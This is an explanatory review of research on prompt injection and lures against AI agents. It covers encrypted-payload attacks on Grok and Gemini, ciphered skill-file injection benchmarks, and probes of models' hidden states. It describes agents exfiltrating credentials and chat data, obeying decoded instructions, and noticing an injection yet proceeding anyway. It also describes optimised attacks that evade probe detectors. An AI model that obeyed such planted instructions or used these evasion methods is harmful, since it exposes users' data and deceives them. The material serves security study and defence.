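# Whether AI agents recognise prompt injections and lures before or after acting on them

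## How an agent reads untrusted content, acts on it and reports

An AI agent is a large language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a web browser, an email account or a code interpreter and reading what they return. Much of that material comes from strangers. A web page, an email or a shared file may contain instructions planted for any agent that reads it, a technique security researchers call prompt injection. It may also contain bait, such as a fake password, left to see whether an agent would pick it up. Agents sometimes notice these traps and remark on them. The remark can come early enough to prevent harm, in the same message that delivers the trap's contents, or after the harmful command has run. These cases can look much alike in a log of the session.

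### One step of an agent

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop that Codex, OpenAI's software agent, runs. A program around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model extends that prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, producing either a message to the user or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model writes a message to the user.

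A model's context is all the text it receives when it produces its next output. In Codex, each new prompt within a task begins with an exact copy of the previous one. A web page that the agent fetched at its third step is therefore still in the context at its fortieth step, along with the user's request, unless the conversation grows so long that Codex condenses it.

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026) write the same cycle in symbols in *AgentWatcher*. The state of an agent is (I; C₁, T₁, a₁; C₂, T₂, a₂; …), where I is the user's task, each C is text from an outside source, each T is the model's reasoning and each a is an action. An action can be a tool call, a click on a web page or the final answer, and it determines which outside text arrives next. The attacker can write only into the outside text and wants to change the agent's actions. The length of T varies between agents, from nothing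 to hundreds of words.

A tool request has no effect until another program carries it out. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* states that the model never runs anything on its own. If the tool runs on the developer's side, the request first passes through the developer's program, which can refuse it. If the tool runs on Anthropic's servers, as web search and page fetching do, the operation has usually finished by the time the developer's program receives any response. A guard, meaning any check outside the agent's own judgement, has to act between the request and its execution, and the developer does not always have that opportunity.

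The agent reports to the user at the end, after its tools have run. Bolin notes that a software agent's main product is often the code it has changed, and that its closing message mostly marks the end of the work.

### Injections and lures

Prompt injection works because a language model has no built-in way to tell instructions from data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The system's developer thinks of the CV as data, but the model only predicts the next token from the whole prompt, which includes the hidden line as well as the recruiter's request.

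That example is an indirect injection. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the usual distinction in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. In a direct injection, the malicious instruction is in the user's own prompt, while in an indirect one it is in something the system reads. Agents mostly face the indirect kind. The payload is the instruction to the agent, or the harmful content itself. It doesn't have to be in plain language. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), an early study of indirect injection, included an encoded instruction that the model decoded and followed.

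The same sentence can be an attack in one task and a legitimate instruction in another, so no list of forbidden phrases can define an injection. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing a line that asks the reader to send a finished report to a given address. The line is content to describe if the user asked for a summary, but an authorised command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. Attackers exploit this dependence on context. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering. It describes an email, written as a routine follow-up about staff paperwork, that worked on ChatGPT in half of the tests with one particular user request.

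A lure need not contain any instruction. Defenders have long used honeypots (systems with no real purpose, so that any visitor is suspect) and canary credentials (fake keys that raise an alarm when someone uses them). Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, placed such a key where several agents in a small laboratory network could find it. One agent, a legitimate client with the correct key in its prompt, fetched a debugging page, used the key that seemed to have leaked there instead of its own, and lost its access. The page contained no instruction to do this. Unlike an injection, which gives the agent a goal that its user did not set, a plain lure offers an object and relies on the agent to take it while pursuing its own task.

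Prompt injections and lures can overlap. *Say Shibboleth (2026)* reviews honeypots that contain injections, some meant to make an attacking agent reveal itself and others to make it sabotage its own work. Defenders often set the lures, so the agent that recognises one may be the attacker. Recognition can also depend heavily on prompting. In one result the paper cites, an attacking agent correctly identified honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt listed specific clues, and in 19% without them.

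### Exposure, recognition, commitment, effect

Exposure is the first moment the payload, readable or encoded, is in the agent's context. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same definition in *The Window Is in the Reasoning* and note that no monitor could see the injection earlier. An agent can be exposed to an attack without obeying it. Dong and colleagues count an agent as exposed whenever the latest tool result contains an attack, whatever the agent does next.

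Recognition is any sign that the agent has identified the content as an attack or a test. The sign may be a pattern in the model's internal activity, a remark in its reasoning or a statement in its reply. The difference matters because a user normally sees only the reply.

Commitment is the point from which the agent will take the harmful action unless something outside the agent intervenes. Researchers can't observe this point directly, so they have to estimate it by rerunning an agent many times from the same moment and counting how often the runs end the same way.

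The effect is the first consequence outside the model, such as a sent request, a changed file or a reply that reaches a reader. Recognition is late if it comes in the same output as the effect or afterwards.

Exposure comes first and commitment comes no later than effect, but recognition can come at any point after exposure or never happen. The whole sequence can also happen in a single step. Jia and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on simulated banking tasks with its reasoning switched off. In 29% of the runs where the model obeyed the injection, it acted in the same step in which it read the injection. On messaging tasks the figure was 66%.

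Under these definitions, recognising a prompt injection or lure protects against it only if the recognition comes before the first irreversible effect and changes what the agent does.

"Undo" should be read strictly here. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) counts an action as undoable only if a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever is acting already has the power to restore it, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. An edit to a private file with a saved copy can meet all three conditions, but a message to an outsider cannot, even if the sender can delete it. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) includes a middle category for actions whose damage a later action can make up for, such as a mistaken email followed by a correction. A settled payment or the deletion of the only copy of some data falls outside even this middle category.

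The condition about behaviour is there because agents can recognise a danger and still proceed. In 13 trials in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments (2026)*, the agent explicitly recognised the trap but did not put a fully effective safeguard in place, and the payload ran in 10 of them.

In one run from *INFUSE (2026)*, a benchmark of indirect injections, an agent repeated the planted demand in its reasoning as if it were a requirement of the job. The agent then read a file of cloud credentials, copied them into a project file and went back to its work. In another run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing documentation when it read a sample file containing a request to enable remote access. It identified the request as an injection in its reasoning and carried on with the documentation.

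Scoring only whether an agent or a monitor recognised the attack at some point in the run would not show whether recognition came before or after the agent acted. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems (2026)* makes the same point about detectors, that accuracy over a complete run does not show whether anyone could have stopped the run in time.

### A page with an encoded note

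In an invented case, a user asks an agent to summarise a web page about a software update. The page has a block of scrambled characters halfway down, which decodes to a forged security notice with a link to a site that steals passwords. The agent has a code interpreter that could decode the block in one call.

Suppose the agent does not decode the passage. It summarises the article and mentions that the page also contains an encoded passage, unrelated to the request, which it did not decode. The forged notice stays encoded, but the agent cannot tell the user what the passage was, and it would have treated a harmless one the same way.

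Suppose the agent decodes the block and then stops. The interpreter returns the readable notice, which is added to the context. In its reasoning, the model identifies the notice as an attempt to steal passwords, and its reply warns of a hidden phishing message without reproducing it. The agent passes the test because it recognised the attempt after decoding but before any effect, and that recognition changed the reply. It had less margin for error, since the outcome depended on how the model reacted to text already in its context.

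In the last version, the agent decodes the block, prints the full notice, including the link, and warns the user to be careful because it looks like a phishing attempt. Few people could have read the notice in its encoded form, but the agent turns it into plain text and shows it to a possible victim, just as it would have if it had noticed nothing. Many applications display a reply as the model produces it, so the link may appear on the screen before the warning is written. Putting the warning first would help a careful reader, but the notice would still be included if the user pasted the reply into a mailing list or support ticket. A grader who asks whether the agent identified the attack will pass this reply, and it may even look like the best of the three because it describes the trap in the most detail.

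Quoting the decoded note to the user would do little damage, and might be useful, if the note held only an order addressed to agents. It is clearly a failure when the decoded text is itself harmful or when another program acts on the reply.

### Three harms with different clocks

The harm in the invented case is that the payload's text reaches a reader, which happens when the reply arrives. For this reason, Chang and colleagues count the final reply as an action. In one real attack they describe, the agent's only part in a data leak was to write text. It read a spreadsheet with a planted instruction and printed a sequence of characters with data from other rows hidden in it. The terminal displaying the output interpreted the sequence as a command and sent the data out over the network.

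An action that affects outside systems does its harm when the tool call runs, which may be many steps before the agent replies. Chang and colleagues describe another case, in which an agent working on a public bug report on the code-hosting site GitHub followed an injection in the report, collected information from private projects and published it. The injection was designed not to interfere with the requested work, so a user who checked only whether the bug was fixed could have found nothing wrong.

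Some harm comes more slowly, because a payload that stays in the context can influence every later step until someone removes it. If the agent has long-term memory, the payload can also outlast the conversation. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on Microsoft's Copilot in which a document about Albert Einstein contained an instruction that took effect when the user answered a routine question about whether the summary had helped. Either answer caused Copilot to store a malicious rule, which affected later conversations.

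For the page with the encoded note, the harms work out as follows.

| What the agent does | Does the notice reach the reader? | Outside action | What stays in the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the block alone | No | None | The encoded block |
| Decodes it, then stops | No | None beyond the decoding call | The readable notice |
| Decodes it, prints it, adds a warning | Yes | None beyond the decoding call | The readable notice, in both the tool result and the reply |

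A single remark can therefore come too late to prevent one harm but in time to prevent another. An agent that recognises an injection just after printing it, but before a planted payment order goes through, has failed to keep the text from the reader but can still stop the payment. Context is in principle the easiest of the three to repair, since Zhai and colleagues treat it as data that a program can always cut back to an earlier point. But a warning in the reply doesn't remove the payload from the context, so somebody still has to cut it back.

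### AgentDojo and the attack success rate

Many measurements of how agents handle injections come from one simulated environment, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has four sets of tasks, covering office work (email, calendar and files), Slack messaging, travel booking and banking. Each set has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and injection tasks, such as sending money to the attacker. The injected text goes where an outsider could plausibly have written it, for example in the body of an email. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same set gives 629 cases: 40 × 6 for office work, 21 × 5 for messaging, 20 × 7 for travel and 16 × 9 for banking. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a version with more than 900 cases.

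After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts and inboxes to see whether the user's task was completed and whether the attacker's was. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is met. It was 22% for an undefended agent in Wang and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo.

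This figure measures how a run ends, so a run in which the agent transfers the money and then reports a suspicious instruction rightly counts as a success for the attacker. However, the official check counts an attack only if it achieves the whole goal, which excludes a transfer to the attacker's account with the wrong subject line. When Jia and colleagues also counted such partial compliance, the attacker's success rate against Qwen3-8B without reasoning on the banking tasks rose from 34% to 48%.

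An attack success rate also reflects only the attacks that the benchmark includes. Chang and colleagues classified nine benchmarks, including AgentDojo, and found that most focus on visible, plain-language injections that arrive in one piece, have no trigger condition and don't try to alter the agent's memory. A low attack success rate on such a benchmark is weak evidence that an agent would resist an encoded injection.

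## Encoded payloads that must be decoded before they can be recognised

An agent can judge a plain-language injection as soon as it reads it. When the injection is encoded, the agent has the characters in its context but doesn't know what they mean, so it has to decode them first and can recognise the injection only after that.

Before decoding a payload, an agent can still judge the context in which it appears. On a page about a software update, for example, it can see a block of scrambled characters, perhaps with an instruction to decode it, and it knows that the user did not ask for this. An agent could decline to decode the block on those grounds, but its suspicion would often be wrong, since email attachments and plenty of other harmless material are also encoded. *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), by the security company Adversa AI, advises defenders to treat an unreadable block with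 decryption instructions as a reason for review, never for automatic blocking.

### Simple codes and strong encryption

Language models can read many simple codes without help, including the Caesar cipher and Base64. The Caesar cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, and Base64 is a common way of writing computer data as ordinary letters and digits. The Base64-encoded injection in *Not what you've signed up for* worked on Microsoft's Bing Chat as early as 2023.

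A model can't undo strong encryption, such as the AES standard that protects files and web traffic, by predicting the next token. Decryption requires running a program with the right key, which an agent with a code interpreter can do. In an attack that Adversa calls cryptographic context injection, the attacker supplies the key along with the encrypted instruction. The encryption hides the instruction from content filters, which classify text and don't run programs, but not from an agent that runs the decryption program. More generally, as Quanta Magazine has reported, a filter that uses less computing power than the model behind it always leaves gaps.

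The choice of code also affects what an outside observer can see. An agent that reads a simple code unaided may decode it in its reasoning or while writing its reply. It makes no tool request, so a guard has no opportunity to step in as the agent decodes the text.

To decrypt a strongly encrypted payload, the agent has to call a tool that runs code. The program around the model handles both the call, which contains the ciphertext, and the result, which contains the plaintext. Using strong encryption to get past a filter on incoming text therefore makes the decoding easier to see for anyone who records tool calls. Adversa repeated its attack against a coding agent connected to Adversa's monitoring product, and reports that the product stopped the attack as soon as the decoding produced readable text. A developer whose agent runs code on the model provider's servers may not be able to intercept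 the decoded text this way.

### The tests on Grok and Gemini

In Adversa's main demonstration, a user asked Grok, xAI's chat assistant, to summarise a web page. Grok fetched the page, found the encrypted block and decrypted it in its Python interpreter. The decrypted text contained instructions to collect the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and prompts from the conversation, and to open a web address containing them. Grok opened the address, which sent the data to the attacker, without asking the user to confirm or showing a warning. A warning in the summary would have come too late, because the data had already been sent.

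According to Cyber Security News' *Grok Zero-Click Attack Steals Chat Data Using Encrypted Prompt Injection* (2026), the attack on Grok 4.5 Fast worked in roughly 40% of about 20 attempts. The failures came from decryption errors, and nothing blocked the prompt. If that was true of every failure, Grok obeyed the instructions whenever it managed to decrypt them, and only its mistakes in running the decryption protected the user. A version of Grok that was better at running code would then have been easier to attack. With so few attempts, though, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to about 60%.

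The test on Google's Gemini was a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker and tries to make a model produce something it normally refuses. Gemini decrypted text in the user's own prompt, and the plaintext imitated output from the program Gemini had just run. Gemini then wrote instructions for an incendiary weapon and encrypted its answer, so the filter that checks replies had only ciphertext to examine. In The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*, Adversa's lead researcher, Rony Utevsky, explains that the data theft doesn't work on Gemini because its Python interpreter can't access outside websites. The effects of the same weakness can therefore differ greatly depending on what the agent's tools can reach.

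By August the success rate on Gemini had fallen sharply, and Adversa could not tell whether Google had changed its filters, the model or both. The attack on Grok still worked on 19 August 2026, eleven weeks after Adversa first reported it to xAI.

Adversa asserts that the same text would have been less credible if pasted straight into the prompt, but its post reports no run in which Grok received the instructions in plain text. Only that comparison could separate the effect of encryption from Grok's general tendency to follow instructions on web pages. Adversa also sells the product it recommends as a defence against the attack. It responsibly withheld the working payloads, but this makes the tests hard for others to repeat.

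### Trust in the agent's own code output

Adversa attributes Grok's behaviour to a change in where the instruction seems to come from. The instruction starts as a stranger's text on the web page, but after decryption it reaches the model as the output of code that the agent ran itself, with no label connecting it to the page. Adversa argues that the model then relies on this output much as a program relies on its own internal state, and follows instructions that it would have questioned on the page.

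In an August blog post, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes a similar effect with reasoning. He discusses an attack that plants instructions in the record of a model's reasoning, and notes that models are much more likely to follow instructions that reach them this way. It is plausible that models are also more likely to follow instructions in code output, but a finding about reasoning cannot show how much more likely.

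Adversa's explanation can be tested against other data. If it is right, agents should obey a decoded instruction more often when a script outputs the plaintext than when they decode it themselves.

### Encoded instructions in skill files

The largest experiment on these stages separates decoding an instruction from obeying it. In *Encrypted Skills Can Become New Security Exploits If AI Agents Know How to Decipher*, Chen, Chen and Yu (2026) test an attack they call ciphered skill injection, which hides encoded instructions in skills. Skills are guidance files that users install to help an agent with a particular job. Third parties write many of these files and share them in public collections.

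The 139 test cases come from an existing benchmark, Skill-Inject. Each pairs an ordinary user request with a skill file and an attacker's instruction. In one case, the user wants a closing slide added to a financial presentation, and the hidden instruction is to back up the file to a server the user never mentioned. Such a backup would be routine in some offices, so an agent needs context to recognise the instruction as an attack, even in plain language. Agents are also supposed to follow the guidance in a skill file, so an injection there is more likely to work than one on a web page.

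Chen and colleagues ran each case in two versions. In the one-layer version, a Caesar cipher hides the attacker's instruction, and a visible line suggests decoding it. The agent can consult a separate skill that explains the cipher but contains no program. In the two-layer version, the Caesar cipher hides only a note that directs the agent to the real instruction. That instruction is strongly encrypted, and the agent has to run a script to read it.

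GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI model, judged from the record of each run whether the agent tried to decode anything, whether it recovered the complete final instruction, whether it tried to carry that instruction out and whether the attacker's goal was achieved. An action counted only if the judge could verify that the agent had recovered the whole instruction. GPT-6-Luna was also one of the eight models tested, and a model used as a judge can make mistakes that AgentDojo's code checks would not.

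The table gives Chen and colleagues' results in percent. Each arrow goes from the result for one layer to the result for two.

| Model | Tried to decode | Recovered the instruction | Tried to carry it out | Attack succeeded | Success given recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 62.6 → 81.3 | 53.2 → 71.2 | 44.6 → 51.8 | 31.7 → 40.3 | 59.5 → 56.6 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 56.8 → 48.9 | 46.8 → 26.6 | 31.7 → 13.7 | 20.9 → 7.2 | 44.6 → 27.0 |
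| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 91.4 → 100.0 | 84.2 → 93.5 | 64.0 → 57.6 | 47.5 → 36.0 | 56.4 → 38.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.0 → 93.5 | 78.4 → 38.8 | 7.9 → 5.0 | 5.8 → 4.3 | 7.3 → 11.1 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 23.0 → 85.6 | 15.1 → 61.9 | 5.0 → 8.6 | 5.0 → 6.5 | 33.3 → 10.5 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 33.1 → 97.8 | 25.9 → 94.2 | 15.8 → 39.6 | 11.5 → 29.5 | 44.4 → 31.3 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 79.1 → 62.6 | 55.4 → 0.0 | 2.2 → 0.0 | 1.4 → 0.0 | 2.6 → undefined |
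| Claude-Sonnet-5.5 | 62.6 → 42.4 | 60.4 → 36.0 | 30.9 → 2.2 | 20.1 → 2.2 | 33.3 → 6.0 |

Each of the 139 cases accounts for 0.7 percentage points, and chance alone could move a rate near 30% by seven or eight points in either direction. GPT-6-Luna's rise from 5.0% to 6.5% is only two cases, so it means very little.

With one layer, Claude-Haiku-5.5 and Claude-Sonnet-5.5 recovered the instruction about equally often, but the attack succeeded 1.4% of the time on Haiku and 20.1% on Sonnet. Models that decode an instruction about equally well can therefore differ greatly in what they do with it. Decoding ability still matters, since in each of the three families with two models, the attack succeeded more often on the model that recovered the instruction more often, in both versions.

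The attack could succeed without the decoding guide. When Chen and colleagues removed it and told the agent only that the line was ciphertext, the one-layer attack still succeeded in 46.0% of cases on Muse-Glimmer-30B, compared with 47.5% with the guide. On Gemma-4-31B, removing the guide lowered the success rate from 31.7% to 13.7%. They also tried three strong encryption methods on the four open models, and none was consistently the best for the attacker. This is unsurprising, since the agent is given the means to decrypt all three.

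Muse-Glimmer-30B completed 76% of the ordinary tasks with clean files and 72% with the one-layer injection, so a user who judged the agent by its work would have had little reason to suspect anything.

### How recovery and obedience combine

The success rates in the table follow from a simple identity:

success rate = recovery rate × success given recovery

With one layer, GPT-6-Sol recovered the instruction in 36 of 139 cases (25.9%), and the attack succeeded in 16 of those 36 (44.4%), for an overall success rate of 11.5%. With two layers, it recovered the instruction in 131 of 139 cases (94.2%), and the attack succeeded in 41 of those 131 (31.3%), for an overall success rate of 29.5%. The attack succeeded about two and a half times as often with two layers because recovery rose by a factor of 3.6, while success given recovery fell by about 30%. If GPT-6-Sol had obeyed recovered instructions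 as often with two layers as with one, the overall success rate would have been about 42%.

Most of the change came from GPT-6-Sol trying to decode something more often, in 136 cases with two layers of encoding compared with 46 with one. Chen and colleagues don't explain the increase, which is odd because the visible line suggesting that the agent decode the text was the same in both versions.

The 44.4% and 31.3% figures describe different sets of runs, so the fall does not necessarily mean that GPT-6-Sol had become more suspicious. With one layer, GPT-6-Sol mostly left the ciphertext alone, and the 36 runs in which it recovered the instruction may have been those in which it was most likely to comply with the file. The 131 runs with two layers include many in which it might have stopped earlier.

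The same figures bear on Adversa's idea about trust, because a script outputs the final instruction in the two-layer version and the agent gets no script in the one-layer version. If agents generally trusted code output more than their own decoding, then among runs where the agent recovered the instruction, the success rate should have been higher with two layers. It was lower for six of the seven models that have a figure for both versions. The exception is Qwen3.8-27B, whose percentages are based on eight and six successes.

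This is evidence against a strong, general version of the idea, but it isn't conclusive, because a file with two layers of encoding looks stranger than one with a single layer, some agents may have written their own code to solve the Caesar cipher, and the runs that reached the end differed between versions. A clean test would give agents the same instruction in plain text, in a code they can read unaided, and as script output. Chen and colleagues report no plain-text version of these files, so their experiment cannot show how much the encoding helps or hinders the attack.

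The main tests used skill files that GPT-6-Sol had shortened, which also favoured the attacker. The researchers ran the two-layer attack on the four open models with the original, longer files as well. With those files, Gemma-4-31B tried to decode something in 4.3% of cases instead of 81.3%, and the attack's success rate fell from 40.3% to 1.4%. The success rate fell from 36.0% to 8.6% on Muse-Glimmer-30B and to zero on Qwen3.8-27B.

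Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra guidance in a long file draws the agent's attention away from the ciphertext, though the rewriting also changed the wording and layout, which may also have lowered the rates. If they are right, most of this protection comes from agents overlooking the payload. An attacker might overcome it by making the ciphertext more prominent, so the low rates with long files are weak evidence of safety. Those rates are still a good reason not to apply the main results to the skill files people actually install. Screening the files beforehand did little in these tests, as two skill scanners flagged fewer than 5% of the injected files as unsafe.

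### Decoding without obeying

Qwen3.8-27B stands out in the table because it often decoded payloads but rarely obeyed them. With one layer of encoding, it recovered the instruction in 109 cases and tried to carry it out in 11. With two layers, its recovery rate halved, although it tried to decode even more often.

Its run records partly explain this. In some two-layer runs, Qwen3.8-27B solved the Caesar cipher, read the intermediate note, identified it as a prompt injection and stopped. The note told the agent to decrypt something else and do whatever it said, which is suspicious whatever the hidden instruction is. The second layer, which the attacker had added for concealment, therefore gave the agent a chance to recognise the attack before it could read the real payload.

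The one-layer version has no such stopping point, because solving the Caesar cipher reveals the payload itself. An agent that solves the cipher and then stops is therefore counted as having recovered the full instruction in the one-layer version but not in the two-layer version. So the fall in Qwen3.8-27B's recovery rate from 78.4% with one layer to 38.8% with two partly reflects good judgement, and Chen and colleagues point out that it shouldn't be read as an inability to decode. They don't report how many runs ended with the agent stopping after the cipher.

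An agent that decodes an injected instruction but doesn't complete the attack has not necessarily recognised the danger. With one layer of encoding, Muse-Glimmer-30B recovered the instruction in 117 cases, and the attack succeeded in 66 of them. In 23 of the other 51, the agent tried to carry out the instruction and failed, perhaps because a command didn't work. In the remaining 28 it made no attempt. It may have recognised the injection in some of these, but it may also have treated the decoded text as irrelevant or gone back to the user's task.

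The results for the Claude models are harder still to interpret. In 41 of Claude-Sonnet-5.5's one-layer runs and 40 of its two-layer runs, Anthropic's interface returned a refusal error that ended both the run and the user's task. For Claude-Haiku-5.5 the counts were 17 and 4. These errors came from the service, not from the agent's own text, so Chen and colleagues could not tell whether the model had recognised something or a separate filter had stepped in. The one-layer attack still succeeded in 28 of Sonnet's runs. Haiku never recovered the final instruction in the two-layer version, although it tried to decode something in 87 cases, and four refusals are too few to explain that. It may have stopped deliberately, like Qwen3.8-27B, or been unable to finish the decryption.

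### When the decoded text is itself the harm

All these success rates concern harm done by an action. For the invented page with a forged security notice, the harm is that someone reads the notice. Suppose the reader sees whatever the agent decodes, either in the reply or in a display of the agent's tool output. Success given recovery is then 100% by definition, and the identity reduces to:

failure rate = recovery rate

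Whether the agent goes on to obey the text, ignore it or condemn it makes no difference to this number.

The models rank quite differently by recovery rate than by attack success rate. With one layer of encoding, Qwen3.8-27B is one of the safer models in the table if the payload is an order to the agent, with an attack success rate of 5.8%. If the payload is harmful to read, its recovery rate of 78.4% makes it the second most exposed of the eight. Claude-Haiku-5.5 has an attack success rate of 1.4% and a recovery rate of 55.4% with one layer, and GPT-6-Sol has rates of 29.5% and 94.2% with two. Attack success rate alone would hide this exposure, because an agent that decodes every payload but doesn't follow the instructions gets an excellent score.

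These recovery rates are upper limits on the true failure rate, and the experiment gives no way to estimate how much lower that rate would be. An agent can decode a text and keep it out of its reply, and Chen and colleagues did not measure how often the decoded text reached the user. Their payloads were also instructions to agents, most of which would do little harm to a person who read them. An agent might be more careful with a decoded phishing message than with a decoded request for a backup.

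Agents may not reliably keep such text out of their replies. A user who asks about a page generally wants to know what is on it, and a specific warning is usually more helpful than a vague one. The most specific warning quotes the payload, and the agent can easily copy the plaintext because it is already in its context when it starts to reply. The reply can then both deliver the payload and flag it, as in the invented case, and the reader receives both unless a program holds the reply for checking. As the Gemini test showed, that check can also fail if the agent has encrypted what it wrote.

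## What a model registers internally when it reads an injection

A model could recognise a plain-language injection before it writes anything, since it has already processed the text by then. Researchers can examine the numbers the model computed during that processing. Several groups did this in 2026 and found strong signs of injections inside models that went on to obey them, though it is less clear what those signs represent.

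### Hidden states and linear probes

A language model passes its context through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that the later layers work from. In Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 36 layers, each list has 2,560 numbers. Nobody can tell what a list represents by looking at it, but a researcher can train a simple classifier on many examples and test whether it can extract a particular fact from the hidden states.

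The simplest such classifier is a linear probe, which computes a score:

z = w·h + b

The score is z = w·h + b, where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights with one for each number in h, w·h is the sum of the products, and b is a constant. The formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the score into a probability. Training adjusts w and b, but not the language model, so that p is high for examples with an injection and low for examples without one.

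The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random example with an injection gets a higher score than a random example without one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The share of attacks the probe catches depends on the threshold, which also determines the number of false alarms, so an AUROC of 0.95 doesn't mean that the probe catches 95% of attacks.

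This line of work began with Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), who compared a model's hidden states before and after it read outside text and looked for a shift away from the user's task.

### Exposure signals in eight models

Dong and colleagues trained probes on eight open models, from a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters to Kimi-K3 with 2.8 trillion, as the models worked through AgentDojo tasks. Each time the agent was about to respond, they recorded the hidden state at the end of the prompt and labelled it 1 if the latest tool result contained an injection and 0 otherwise.

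The strictest test used kinds of task, attack wording and standing instructions that all differed from those in the training data. The best probe for each model reached an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979, while random directions averaged 0.46 to 0.59. Dong and colleagues used the test data to pick the best layer for each model, so the figures are somewhat inflated. The best layer was the second of 32 in one Qwen model and the 92nd of 93 in Kimi-K3.

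The label records whether a model met an injection, not whether it obeyed. The probe for Qwen3-8B scored 0.976, and attacks succeeded in 24.1% of the runs in which that model met an injection. The probe for GLM-5.2, a model with 753 billion parameters, scored 0.949, but attacks succeeded in only 0.4% of its runs. A strong exposure signal is therefore little help in predicting whether a model will obey. Dong and colleagues also trained probes on Qwen3-8B to predict whether the attack would eventually succeed. These probes had an AUROC of 0.825 to 0.891 across the held-out tests, compared with 0.959 to 0.976 for exposure.

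A probe on Qwen3-8B's hidden states could also detect injections in transcripts of other models' runs, about as well as probes on those models' own hidden states. This could help developers who can't access the internals of the model they use. It also suggests that the probe responds mostly to the text itself rather than to anything particular to the agent under attack.

The signal weakens as the agent acts. On Qwen3-8B, the best AUROC fell from 0.935 at the end of the reasoning to 0.794 just after the tool call.

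Dong and colleagues then tried two adaptive attacks on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-31B. In the first, another language model rewrote injections until the agent obeyed them. On 500 successful runs for each model, the existing probes reached AUROCs of 0.999 for Qwen and 0.992 for Gemma. In the second, each injection came with a request that the model not represent its exposure internally, and the probes reached 1.000 and 0.956. The first result is the clearest evidence that a strong internal signal can accompany a successful attack, because the agent obeyed the injection in every run tested.

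However, neither attack involved a search for wording that would lower the probe's score. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran such a search against their own detector on Qwen3-4B. At a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms, the detector caught every ordinary attack but only about 48% of the optimised ones, and the model still complied with the optimised attacks.

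### Recognition without reaction

Dong and colleagues describe a gap between what these models encode and what they do, and ran two experiments to find where it comes from.

Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text, which gives a base model, and then train it further to act as an assistant. Probes on the base versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B reached AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945, so the signal was present before the models learned to behave as assistants. Wen and colleagues found the same with Qwen3-4B. A probe on the first layer perfectly separated injections from ordinary questions in both the base and assistant versions. The base model complied with 65% of the injections and the assistant with 28%, so the later training changed how the model acted on the information.

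In the second experiment, Dong and colleagues looked at what Qwen3-8B wrote after reading an injection. They took 634 turns in which the agent had just read an injection that the probe detected, and had GPT-5.4 sort them into three classes.

| Class | What the judge found | Turns | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deliberation | The reasoning never considers an injection or a conflict with the user's task | 196 | 30.9% |
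| Recognition but no reaction | The reasoning recognises the risk, but no successful defence follows in that turn | 298 | 47.0% |
| No failure | The reasoning makes a defensive judgement, and the action does not advance the attacker's goal | 140 | 22.1% |

In the largest class, the agent remarked on the problem before making the tool call, but the user was still not protected because the agent changed the call too little or not at all.

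These shares come from one small model under some of the attacks that worked best against it, so they shouldn't be taken as typical of agents. The judge also had only the reasoning and tool call from a single turn, without the user's request or the injection, so it could easily have misjudged which of the two an action served.

A failure in one turn did not always mean that the attack succeeded. The no-failure label had 92.9% precision and 47.8% recall in predicting that the attack would eventually fail. About 130 of the 140 no-failure turns came from runs in which the attack failed, but so did about 142 of the other 494 turns. Agents often escape an attack without any explicit defence, perhaps because they lose track of the injected task or carry it out wrongly.

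### Where compliance becomes controllable

A probe shows that a layer contains information, but not whether that layer affects what the model does. Wen and colleagues tested this directly with activation patching. They set up Qwen3-4B as a customer service assistant meant to answer only questions about one company, and gave it 300 queries, some of them attacks. Whenever the model complied with an attack, they repeated the run up to a chosen layer, replaced the hidden state of the last prompt token with the average from runs in which the model had resisted, and let the run continue. The flip rate is the share of these cases in which the model then resisted.

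| Layer of 36 | 1 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 28 | 32 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 3.6% | 7.1% | 15.5% | 90.5% | 89.3% | 85.7% | 88.1% |

A probe could distinguish attacks from harmless queries with at least 80% accuracy at every layer, but changing the hidden state had little effect in the first half of the network. Across five models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the flip rate peaked between 63% and 91% of the way through the layers.

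"Late" here refers to depth in the network. All 36 layers process the prompt before the model produces its first output token, so even a late layer runs before any remark or action.

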